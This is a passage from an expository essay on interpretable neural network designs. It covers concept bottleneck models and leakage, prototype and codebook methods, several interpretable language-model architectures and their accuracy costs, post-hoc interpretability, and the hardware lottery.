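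Khan and colleagues addressed that weakness. LVQ guarantees that an input will keep its label if it moves less than a certain distance. If the nearest prototype of the correct class is 3 away and the nearest prototype of any other class is 5 away, that distance is half the difference, or 1. But the guarantee applies to the learned features, where a tiny change to the pixels can become a large move. If the network never stretches distances by more than a factor L, the safe distance in pixels is the safe distance in features divided by L.

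Khan and colleagues therefore penalized the network for stretching distances too much. On MNIST, the LVQ version kept about 53 per cent accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by a fifth of its range, while every network trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10 the network still broke the intended limit for 95 per cent of the pairs tested, and on Imagenette the LVQ version's normal accuracy dropped from 76.4 to 67.2 per cent. They concluded that their networks were not yet robust enough on photographs to be truly interpretable.

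### Concept bottlenecks and corrections

A concept bottleneck model replaces the prototypes with named concepts. Suppose a camera photographs the pump's two gauges. A convolutional network estimates the temperature as 0.7 and the pressure as 0.3, and passes these values to the small MLP from the first section, which reports a fault with an output of 0.99. An engineer looks at the photograph, sees that the pressure is 0.8, and corrects the estimate. The MLP's output then drops to 0.01. Anyone who can read the gauges can make this correction without understanding the convolutional network.

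Models of this kind existed by 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Another used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, to identify the same 200 bird species as ProtoPNet. People had to label the concepts in the training data, but not in new images.

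The team trained the model's two halves in three ways. The independent version trains the second half on the true concepts, the sequential version trains it on the first half's predictions, and the joint version trains both halves together. The X-ray errors in the table are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Birds misidentified | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
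| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The concepts made X-ray grading slightly more accurate, probably because doctors use the same concepts to define the grades. They made bird identification less accurate, although joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the concept scores adapt to the task.

Corrections made a larger difference. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts for each X-ray with the recorded values, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent version did best when all ten were replaced, because it had learned from true concepts. One joint model, trained with little priority on the concepts, became slightly worse when they corrected its concepts. So a model can have named concepts and good accuracy without using the concepts as a person would expect.

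The concepts also made the models rely less on the background. When the team pasted birds of each species onto one type of background for training and another for testing, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint concept model 48.2 per cent.

### Hidden information in concept scores

A concept score is usually a degree of confidence, and its exact value can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a concept model whose only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the correct values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the two scores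 with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The scores worked because they depend on how far each image lies from the border of a concept. For example, a 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the second network can use that difference. Researchers call this leakage, and it occurred even though the first network learned its concepts without any information about odd and even digits.

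Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another test, the right answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent conditions were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Predictions based only on the true values of those two concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third condition through the scores for the other two.

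Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding each score to yes or no, an obvious fix, may not be enough, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image surprisingly well. Neither adding spare units for missing concepts nor removing the correlations between concepts kept the named concepts free of other information.

Measuring leakage is difficult too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in an energy-based model by either of two measures. But that model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the low score isn't evidence that the concepts explain its answers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept scores so that they no longer match their names. If a model depends on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall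 to chance. A model that gets its concept scores from software instead of human labels leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while a model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3 per cent. Training gave the second model an extra penalty for wrong answers after its predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, which kept human corrections effective. For each species, the five units it weighted most heavily were nearly the same as in the model without leakage.

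This is a practical compromise, but I think it gives up more legibility than those measures suggest. The extra 26 points of accuracy depend on information that the 22 concepts don't contain. The five largest weights also reveal little about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones, as with the hospital patient whose risk came mostly from 4,450 minor terms. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain the answer either.

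### Codebooks in image and audio models

Some of the old prototype methods survive in systems that are not designed to be legible. In 2017 Aaron van den Oord and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with a codebook in the middle. The first half of the network turns an image into a grid of vectors, and the program replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the codebook. The second half reconstructs the image from those entries. In one version, a 32 by 32 grid of entries from a codebook of 512 represented a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels in about a fortieth of the space.

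Choosing the nearest entry blocks backpropagation, which is also why self-organizing maps were hard to stack. The VQ-VAE avoids this problem by copying the error signal from the second half of the network to the first, as if no vector had been replaced. Each chosen entry also moves towards the vectors it replaced, as the winning prototype does in a self-organizing map, but its neighbours do not move with it.

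The operation is therefore the same, but the VQ-VAE comes from vector quantization rather than from Kohonen's maps or LVQ. Vector quantization is a compression method for which Yoseph Linde, Andrés Buzo and Robert Gray published a standard algorithm in 1980. LVQ drew on the same tradition. LVQ researchers soon noticed the connection, and *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) cites the VQ-VAE paper alongside early combinations of LVQ and deep learning.

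Kohonen's speech prototypes could be printed as spectra, but a VQ-VAE entry is a list of learned features, and its effect on the picture also depends on the entries around it. Audio systems such as Google's SoundStream and Meta's EnCodec use several codebooks in a row, each encoding what the previous ones missed, so an entry in the eighth codebook is a small correction to the combined output of the first seven. Engineers use these codes because they are compact and another network can learn to predict them in sequence, like words.

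### Attention as a weighted average

Attention is the operation that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use to combine information from different parts of their input. Each position in the input has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both lists of numbers. For a query q, the network computes

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√n) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√n)

and n is the number of entries in each key. The weights aᵢ add up to 1, so the output is an average of the values, with more weight on positions whose keys match the query.

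An RBF network that divides each response by the total also computes a weighted average, with exp(−|q − kᵢ|²/s²) in place of attention's exp(q·kᵢ/√n). Because |q − k|² = |q|² − 2q·k + |k|², the two formulas give identical weights if all the keys have the same Euclidean length and s² = 2√n. When the keys differ in length, attention favours the longer ones. For example, if the query is (1, 0), the keys are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and s² is still 2√n, the RBF formula gives 80 per cent of the weight to the first key, which matches the query exactly, while attention gives 80 per cent to the second.

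The resemblance to prototypes is looser than it appears from the formula, because an RBF network stores fixed centres, while a transformer computes new keys for every input. Attention also did not develop from RBF networks. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2014 to help a translation network find the relevant words in the original sentence, and they scored each match with a small MLP instead of a distance. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google built the transformer around the dot-product version in 2017. Descriptions of attention as an average weighted by similarity came later.

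Attention weights are easy to display, and Espinosa Zarlenga notes that people often misinterpret them as the reasons for an answer, despite strong evidence that the weights don't generally reflect how a model reaches its decisions. A large weight shows that a position contributed to the average, but not which of its features affected the answer. After the first few layers, each position also contains information from many others, so a large weight on one word may reflect information from elsewhere in the text.

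## Language models built to be interpretable

Legible designs are hard to apply to language because text, unlike a credit file, doesn't come with a short list of meaningful variables. Even so, between 2022 and 2026 several groups rebuilt parts of the transformer so that a person could read more of it. Most also measured the drawbacks of these changes.

### Why single units are hard to read

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each of a series of layers, attention adds information from other tokens to each list, and then an MLP processes each list separately and adds its result. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear step turns each list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

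Single units in these MLPs often respond to unrelated things. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using a separate direction for each feature and allowing the directions to overlap.

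Suppose two units represent three features. The network can point the features 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and read each one by taking the dot product with its direction. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which max(0, z) turns into zero. When two features are present, their readings are only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, such as Korean text and web requests. But all three features change the first unit, so no one can tell from that unit alone which of them is present.

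Large networks have far more room for superposition. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that fits over a million directions into 1,024 dimensions, with no two overlapping by more than about 6 per cent. Superposition is an extreme case of the distributed code that Hinton and colleagues recommended in 1986, and it uses a limited number of units efficiently for much the same reason.

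### SoLU and the features it may have hidden

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to discourage superposition by changing one function in the MLP. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each unit's total by its share of the layer's activity:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

If four units have totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps 95 per cent of its value. If all four have a total of 2, each keeps a quarter. The network therefore gets a stronger signal when a feature has its own unit than when it is spread over several.

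Evaluators read the passages that activated each unit most strongly and tried to say what they had in common. They found a clear meaning for about 60 per cent of units in the SoLU models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary models. But SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size.

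That step may have undone part of the gain. Rescaling magnifies faint signals, so the network could again spread a feature thinly over many units and recover it afterwards. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features easier to read while hiding others. Their test could not rule this out, because it used only the passages that each unit responded to most strongly.

### Weight-sparse transformers

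In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took the more drastic approach of forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. A unit with only a few connections can't easily share a feature with hundreds of other units.

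The team then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of units that could still do a given task drawn from Python code. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One MLP unit detects that a quotation mark is present, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies the result to the place where the quotation ends. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

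These models are impressively legible, but the OpenAI team estimated that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary ones, partly because current chips handle scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the team chose tasks simple enough to have a small solution.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs kept the ordinary transformer and added a concept bottleneck at its end. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the result, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Its concept module takes the final list of numbers for each token, h, and replaces it with

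h̄ = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for concepts that the model found without labels, and ε is the remainder of h. The step that scores the vocabulary is linear, so each score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these concepts and the remainder. If the word "goal" scores 6, the program might report that 3.5 came from a concept for football, 1.5 from other concepts and 1 from the remainder.

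Koh and colleagues needed people to label 112 concepts for their bird model. Guide Labs needed far more concepts and used language models to find them. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into 33,732 named concepts, and marked which concepts appeared in each passage of the training text. In a small test, people rated how well a concept's name fitted its most typical words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

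Steerling-8B also has 101,196 unnamed concepts, which complicate its most important measure of legibility. After the main training and a shorter second stage, named and unnamed concepts together contributed 87.6 per cent of the size of the average score, and the remainder contributed the other 12.4 per cent. A later round of training on instructions raised the concepts' share to 89.3 per cent, while a measure of the overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose by 85 per cent. The more they overlap, the less completely a named concept's contribution measures the full influence of that idea.

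In a trial with a smaller model, Guide Labs removed the remainder, ε, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, but the model lost so much ability that the team put ε back. The layers before the module are those of an ordinary transformer, so a reader can see that the football concept raised the score for "goal", but not how the network identified the passage as being about football. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not present the whole model as understandable.

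In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) examined how many named concepts Steerling-8B relies on. About 500 accounted for nearly all of the model's final representation when the researchers left unnamed concepts out of the calculation. When they restricted the model to 16, few enough for a person to read through, its predictions got worse.

Adjusting a named concept should also change what the model writes. At first, steering Steerling-8B often had no effect, and about a third of the concepts tested never switched on at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, and its combined score for expressing the chosen concept and writing fluently rose from 1.020 to 1.148 out of 2. Before this extra training, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt had scored 1.156.

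### What Steerling-8B cost

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds "a small, fixed scaling offset" and that this penalty does not grow with scale. They describe the evidence as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets they list range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for the ordinary models, a factor of 17, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for the concept models, a factor of 31.

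Extrapolating from these small models is also risky. The concept module is the same length at every model size, so it makes up 89 per cent of the smallest model but only about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. This handicaps the smallest concept models and makes the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast. For models that predict the next token, the fitted curves imply that unlimited computation would reduce the loss (the prediction error) to 1.857 without concepts and 1.193 with them. The second estimate is very uncertain, and the handicap is the likelier explanation for the gap, because a constraint on the model can't make text that much more predictable.

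No one has trained a matching conventional model for Steerling-8B, so the performance lost to its interpretable design at full size is unknown. Madsen and colleagues compare it with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Before instruction training, its average score was 10 per cent below that of five such models. Afterwards, on a partly different set of tests, it was 26 per cent below the same five. These gaps reflect differences in data, computation and training method as well as the effect of the concepts. For example, Steerling-8B fills in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right, and Guide Labs found that a badly chosen masking schedule had damaged its general knowledge.

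### The Prototype Transformer

The Prototype Transformer replaces attention with 32 prototypes in each layer. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, treat each prototype as a channel through which earlier tokens can influence later ones. The network compares every token with all 32 prototypes and divides it among them in shares that add up to 1. At token i, channel k then holds a weighted average of the earlier tokens j:

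mₖ = Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) wⱼₖvⱼ / Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) wⱼₖ

The share of token j in channel k is wⱼₖ, and its content is vⱼ. The parameter βₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast a token's influence on the channel decays. That influence halves about every 6.6 tokens when βₖ = 0.9 and at every token when βₖ = 0.5. A reader can therefore tell from βₖ alone whether a channel tracks punctuation or the topic of a paragraph.

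These prototypes are lists of learned features, so they cannot be printed as examples. Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten passages that activated each prototype most and asked a language model to score how clearly one theme stood out. Prototypes averaged 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the best features that a separate program extracted from an ordinary transformer and 3.2 for a meaningless control. However, the average prototype still mixed almost four unrelated themes.

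The team found better evidence that the prototypes matter by disabling individual ones. Disabling one that responded to female terms lowered the probability of the word "women" by 3.1 per cent on average and by up to 16.6 per cent, with almost no effect on the model's general accuracy.

The team trained its largest Prototype Transformer on a dataset of 250 million tokens. The model reached a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary transformer of the same width and depth. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. A language model that judged samples of both models' writing nonetheless rated the Prototype Transformer's higher, by a margin equivalent to winning 57 per cent of comparisons.

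The 32 channels seem to limit how much context the network can use. In smaller models, lengthening the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the ordinary transformer's perplexity from 62.7 to 61.9 but raised the Prototype Transformer's from 80.7 to 83.0.

### The ParityTransformer

Mack and colleagues placed a bottleneck before the MLP in every layer. The bottleneck represents each token as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and the MLP receives only that combination. Any feature that affects the MLP must therefore be among the active directions.

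A learned dictionary of this size would take too much memory, so the program calculates each direction from its number. It writes the number in binary and, for each coordinate, counts the ones among certain digits. An even count gives a plus sign and an odd count a minus sign. With four coordinates, for example, the program might count no digits for the first coordinate, the last digit for the second, the first digit for the third and both digits for the fourth. The number 01 then gives the signs (+, −, +, −), and 10 gives (+, +, −, −). These agree in two places and disagree in two, so the directions are at right angles. When there are more directions than coordinates, some overlap is unavoidable, but a suitable choice of digits keeps it small.

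The directions in the dictionary have no assigned meanings in advance. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire readable meanings if only a few can be active at once. The program finds the active ones quickly by arranging the directions in a hierarchy and checking only those below directions it has already selected.

The version with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens of text to match an ordinary model of the same size trained on 3 billion, and it took 1.22 times as long per token. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 8 times the training time. The same calculation gives 14 times for a model with about 200 million parameters, and 19 times for a version of that smaller model with a deeper hierarchy. Mack and colleagues quote a range of 8 to 14 times.

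The team's legibility tests gave mixed results. Changing the ParityTransformer's answers on three simple language tasks took fewer edits with its own features than with features extracted from an ordinary transformer. But its features were harder for a language model to describe, scoring 0.796 compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of extracted features. The team also left attention without a bottleneck because adding one there made the results less readable.

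### The Dual-Stream Transformer

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream in two, which makes it easier to see which part of the network added what. Attention adds its results only to a token stream, and the MLPs add theirs only to a context stream. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised its loss by 36 per cent, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5 per cent, so the two carry different information.

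The design also limits communication between heads, the parallel copies of attention within each layer. An ordinary transformer of this size mixes the output of its heads through a 516-by-516 table of weights. Kerce and Fox's recommended version uses a 6-by-6 table, whose numbers set how strongly each head influences the others. A person can print all 36 numbers and see that one head serves as a hub. In the strictest version, the heads and the matching parts of the MLPs can't mix.

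Compared with full mixing, the small table raised the loss by 2.5 per cent and the strictest version raised it by 7.9 per cent. Both figures exclude the increase from splitting the stream, because the baseline already had two streams. In a separate test, that split raised the loss by about 3 per cent.

Kerce and Fox also sharpened attention in trained models until each head drew almost entirely on one token. The models kept working, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models use simple, discrete procedures. But the fully mixed model also kept working, with loss rising 20 per cent compared with 16 per cent in the recommended version, so the result is weak evidence about the legible design in particular. A reader who knows which heads communicate must also still work out what information they pass on.

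### Measuring the interpretability tax

The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Largest size | Training data | Baseline | Measured tax | Test of legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | 1.35 trillion tokens | Ordinary twins for small models only | Unknown at full size | Share of each score due to concepts; steering; ratings by a language model |
| Prototype Transformer | 12 layers, 512 wide | 250 million tokens | Ordinary transformer of the same width and depth | 14% higher perplexity | Ratings by a language model; disabling prototypes |
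| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | 20 billion tokens | Ordinary transformer trained to equal loss | About 8 times the training time | Editing features; descriptions by a language model |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | 23 or 29 million parameters (the paper gives both) | School lessons, 2 million samples | Two streams with full mixing | 2.5% to 7.9% higher loss | Removing streams; sharpening attention |

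The 2.5 per cent and 8-times figures are in different units, so they cannot be compared directly. Madsen and colleagues found that the loss of ordinary next-token models is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.06, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by only 13 per cent. The next table uses this relationship to put the designs on one scale. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the Prototype Transformer's 14 per cent higher perplexity corresponds to about 4 per cent higher loss.

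| Design | Extra loss at equal computation | Extra computation for equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-Stream, small mixing table | 2.5% | 1.5 times |
| Prototype Transformer | 4% | 2 times |
| Dual-Stream, no mixing | 7.9% | 3.5 times |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3 billion parameters | 13% | 8 times |

The conversion is rough, because the designs used different data and the first three comparisons didn't hold computation exactly equal. But it shows that making up a loss of a few per cent can take a lot more computation.

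The result can also depend on what the researcher holds equal. Matching parameter counts can favour either the legible model or the ordinary one. In Guide Labs' smallest test, adding the concept module increased a transformer from 9.2 million parameters to 82.8 million. An ordinary model with 82.8 million parameters would have been a much stronger baseline. In the Dual-Stream Transformer, the legible version is the smaller one because its small mixing tables remove about 3.2 million weights, and this may explain some of its extra loss.

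Comparing models on equal data can also give a different result from comparing them on equal training time. The ParityTransformer takes only 22 per cent longer per token than its baseline, but it needs 6.7 times as much text. A developer with spare text and few chips would care mainly about the total time, while one that has already used all the good text it can find might not be able to train the model at all. The Prototype Transformer performs fewer arithmetic operations than its baseline, but in one test it trained at a third of the speed.

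The ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model that Mack and colleagues used for comparison was trained on about two tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb recommends about 20. A smaller ordinary model trained on more text might have reached the same loss with less computation. If so, the interpretable model needs more than 8 times as much computation as an ordinary one to reach that loss.

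### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Under their theory, the Standard Interpretable Model, a model must meet three conditions to be interpretable to a user with limited time. Its concepts must mean what the user takes them to mean, its output must depend on the input only through those concepts, and it must combine them in a way simple enough to follow.

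By the theory's own reasoning, these conditions usually cost accuracy. Concepts computed from a text can't contain more information about the next word than the text does, and they usually contain less. Barbiero and colleagues recover the difference by adding a second, opaque part:

prediction = F(c) + r(z)

F is a simple function of the concepts c, and r is an unrestricted function of the network's internal representation z. If the two are trained together, r can account for most of the output and F for very little. The program therefore trains F as if r did not exist, and trains r only to correct F's errors. A user can switch r off at any time and get exactly the concept model that training F alone would have produced.

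They tested this on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Using concepts alone, the model had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model. If the ordinary model typically gave the right token a probability of 1 in 5, the concepts alone would give it less than 1 in 50. Adding r closed most of the gap.

So the experiment doesn't support the claim as stated. The accurate model gets its accuracy from r, which nobody can read, and the part people can read is far less accurate. The trade-off between accuracy and legibility remains, but it is now between parts of the same model.

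The separation is still useful because users can rely on the controls, even though the controls explain only part of the prediction. When r was free to learn alongside the concepts, changing a concept had only about a third of the effect on the output that it had in a model with concepts alone. In the new design, it had about two-thirds of that effect, and the effect was the same whether r was on or off.

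### Could a frontier model be legible?

Nobody has trained a legible language model that rivals the best opaque ones, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the complexity comes from the task. A model that can discuss tax law, fix software and write in Korean needs an enormous number of features, so any complete description of it would be very long. On this view, a more legible model of equal ability may not exist.

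Theoretical work on superposition gives this some support. Mack and colleagues cite results by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit suggesting that a well-trained MLP of width d can compute with up to roughly d² features, or about a million at a width of 1,024. A network kept readable by giving each unit only one feature would need about a thousand times as many units to represent them all.

The opposing view is that legible models of equal ability exist but take longer to find. Thousands of engineers have refined ordinary transformers for almost a decade, whereas Yordanov and colleagues describe theirs as a first version. The disadvantage of legible designs may also shrink as models grow. The ParityTransformer needed 9.4 times as much text as its baseline at about 200 million parameters and 6.7 times as much at 1.3 billion. In Guide Labs' small models, the named concepts matched their labels better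 with more training.

Two sizes of ParityTransformer are too few to show a trend, and Steerling-8B's overhead shrinks with scale only if the list of concepts stays fixed. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the module would make up less than 1 per cent of a frontier model, but they also hope to expand the list to millions. In their test model, which has about 5.7 billion parameters, each named concept uses 7,680 parameters. A million named concepts would use 7.7 billion, more than the rest of the model, unless they shared some parameters as the unnamed concepts already do.

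The two views imply different results for larger models. If the complexity is in the task, the performance gap between legible and opaque models should widen, or the readable parts should become too numerous for anyone to survey. If legible designs are merely underdeveloped, the gap should level off or shrink as people work on them. The matched comparisons so far stop at a few billion parameters, which is too small to settle the question.

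A person might also be able to follow only single decisions in a legible frontier model. Steerling-8B limits each token to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, so a patient reader could check one token, but a page of 500 tokens would have up to 80,000 concept contributions.

### Reading opaque models after training

Legible designs compete with methods for interpreting ordinary models after training. The simplest of these is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in the model's internal activity. A more ambitious method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that expands each list of internal numbers into a much longer one, with only a few entries active at a time, and then reconstructs the original list. Ideally, each entry stands for one feature that superposition had mixed with others. In 2024 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on its Claude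 3 Sonnet model, and one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Madsen and colleagues object that nothing in ordinary training makes these explanations true. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders that start from different random values find different features. Mack and colleagues add that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights score nearly as high for readable features as those trained on trained transformers. A high score can therefore reflect patterns in the text or in the autoencoder.

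Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is easier than using any of these methods. But Barbiero and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's next-token predictions depended little on the information in its written reasoning. On a scale where 0 means complete dependence and 1 means none, Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8.

The main advantage of these methods is that a company can apply them to its most capable system without retraining it or accepting a worse one. Studies of legible designs also rely on some of the same evidence, since Yordanov et al., Madsen et al. and Mack et al. all used language models to judge whether features made sense.

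Anthropic, which had tried to build legibility into models with SoLU, became a leading developer of methods for interpreting models after training. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers individual prompts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered a small part of what the model was doing.

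## What hardware and ease of training explain

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers cost far more to train than ordinary ones, partly because current chips handle scattered weights badly. Other legible designs may also have lost ground because they didn't suit the hardware of their time. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

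### The case for a hardware lottery

Hooker's main example is the deep network. Researchers had both convolutional networks and backpropagation by 1989, but most of the field showed little interest until about 2012. Hooker blames this largely on the CPU, the general-purpose processor in ordinary computers. A CPU does only a few things at a time and fetches its data through a narrow channel, so it spends much of a large matrix multiplication waiting for data. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

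Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually learned LISP or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to program. Engineers designed some of the period's special-purpose computers around these languages.

This account helps explain why deep networks succeeded in 2012 and not in 1992, but not why the prototype designs declined before then. Those designs ran well on the computers of the 1990s, and RBF networks in particular trained much faster than MLPs. The methods that overtook them, Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition and SVMs in image recognition, ran on the same CPUs.

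### Capsule networks

Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2017, partly to make neural networks more legible. A capsule is a group of units whose output is a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position and size. Each capsule predicts the output of the capsules in the next layer, and over a few rounds it sends more of its signal to those whose outputs match its prediction. Ideally, the strongest links form a tree that a person could read, in which, say, two eyes and a mouth lead to a face.

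Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, report that capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, Google's AI chips. GPUs and TPUs are fast only with a small set of routines that engineers have tuned by hand, and capsules needed a new one. Barham and Isard also tested software that writes routines automatically, but on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced a routine that was still eight times too slow. The best workaround was to build capsules out of existing routines, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary.

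Capsule networks also had problems that better hardware could not fix. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trained 121 versions and found no sign of the trees that capsules were supposed to form. In a typical version with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer ever became active. The links in the middle layers hardly changed from one image to the next, so they could not represent what was in a particular image. The team traced the inactive capsules to gradients that shrank towards zero during training. The best capsule network they knew of classified 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly with one guess, compared with about 91 per cent for the best ordinary networks.

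Faster chips might have helped researchers find these faults sooner or find a version without them. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

### Distance as matrix multiplication

Prototype networks fit modern chips much better than capsules do. Their main calculation is the distance between an input x and a prototype w, and its square expands to

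|x − w|² = |x|² − 2w·x + |w|²

To find the nearest prototype, the program can ignore |x|², which is the same for all of them. It can also compute |w|² once per prototype and reuse it for every input. This leaves the score |w|² − 2w·x, which is lowest for the nearest prototype. For the pump reading (0.7, 0.3), |x|² is 0.58, and the four prototypes score as follows.

| Prototype | Squared length | Dot product with the reading | Score | Squared distance |
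|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, (0.2, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.32 | 0.26 |
| Healthy, (0.8, 0.8) | 1.28 | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0.26 |
| Faulty, (0.2, 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.50 |
| Faulty, (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.62 | −0.56 | 0.02 |

A single matrix multiplication gives the dot products of many inputs with many prototypes. Comparing 10,000 images of 784 pixels with 1,000 prototypes takes 7.84 billion multiplications for the dot products and only 784,000 for the prototypes' squared lengths.

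A layer that finds the nearest of 1,000 prototypes performs the same matrix multiplication as an MLP layer with 1,000 units. For an input x, it can compute w·x − |w|²/2 for each prototype w and choose the prototype with the highest total. Each total is a weighted sum plus a constant, like the total inside any MLP unit. A prototype layer is therefore an ordinary layer in which each unit's weights also determine its constant.

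Engineers have used this expansion for years. *Fast k Nearest Neighbor Search using GPU* (2008) describes comparing an input with every stored example as "perfectly suitable" for a GPU. *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (2017) computes distances with Nvidia's standard matrix routines, and *TPU-KNN* (2022) applies the same expansion on Google's TPUs. In *Somoclu*, a program for training self-organizing maps, Wittek, Gao and colleagues (2013) found the expansion about ten times as fast on a GPU as calculating each distance directly.

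According to Gauntt (2009), one of the earlier neural networks to run on graphics hardware was a self-organizing map, also called a Kohonen map, on an expensive Silicon Graphics workstation. By 2005, seven years before AlexNet, researchers were training these maps on programmable graphics chips.

### Software that came late

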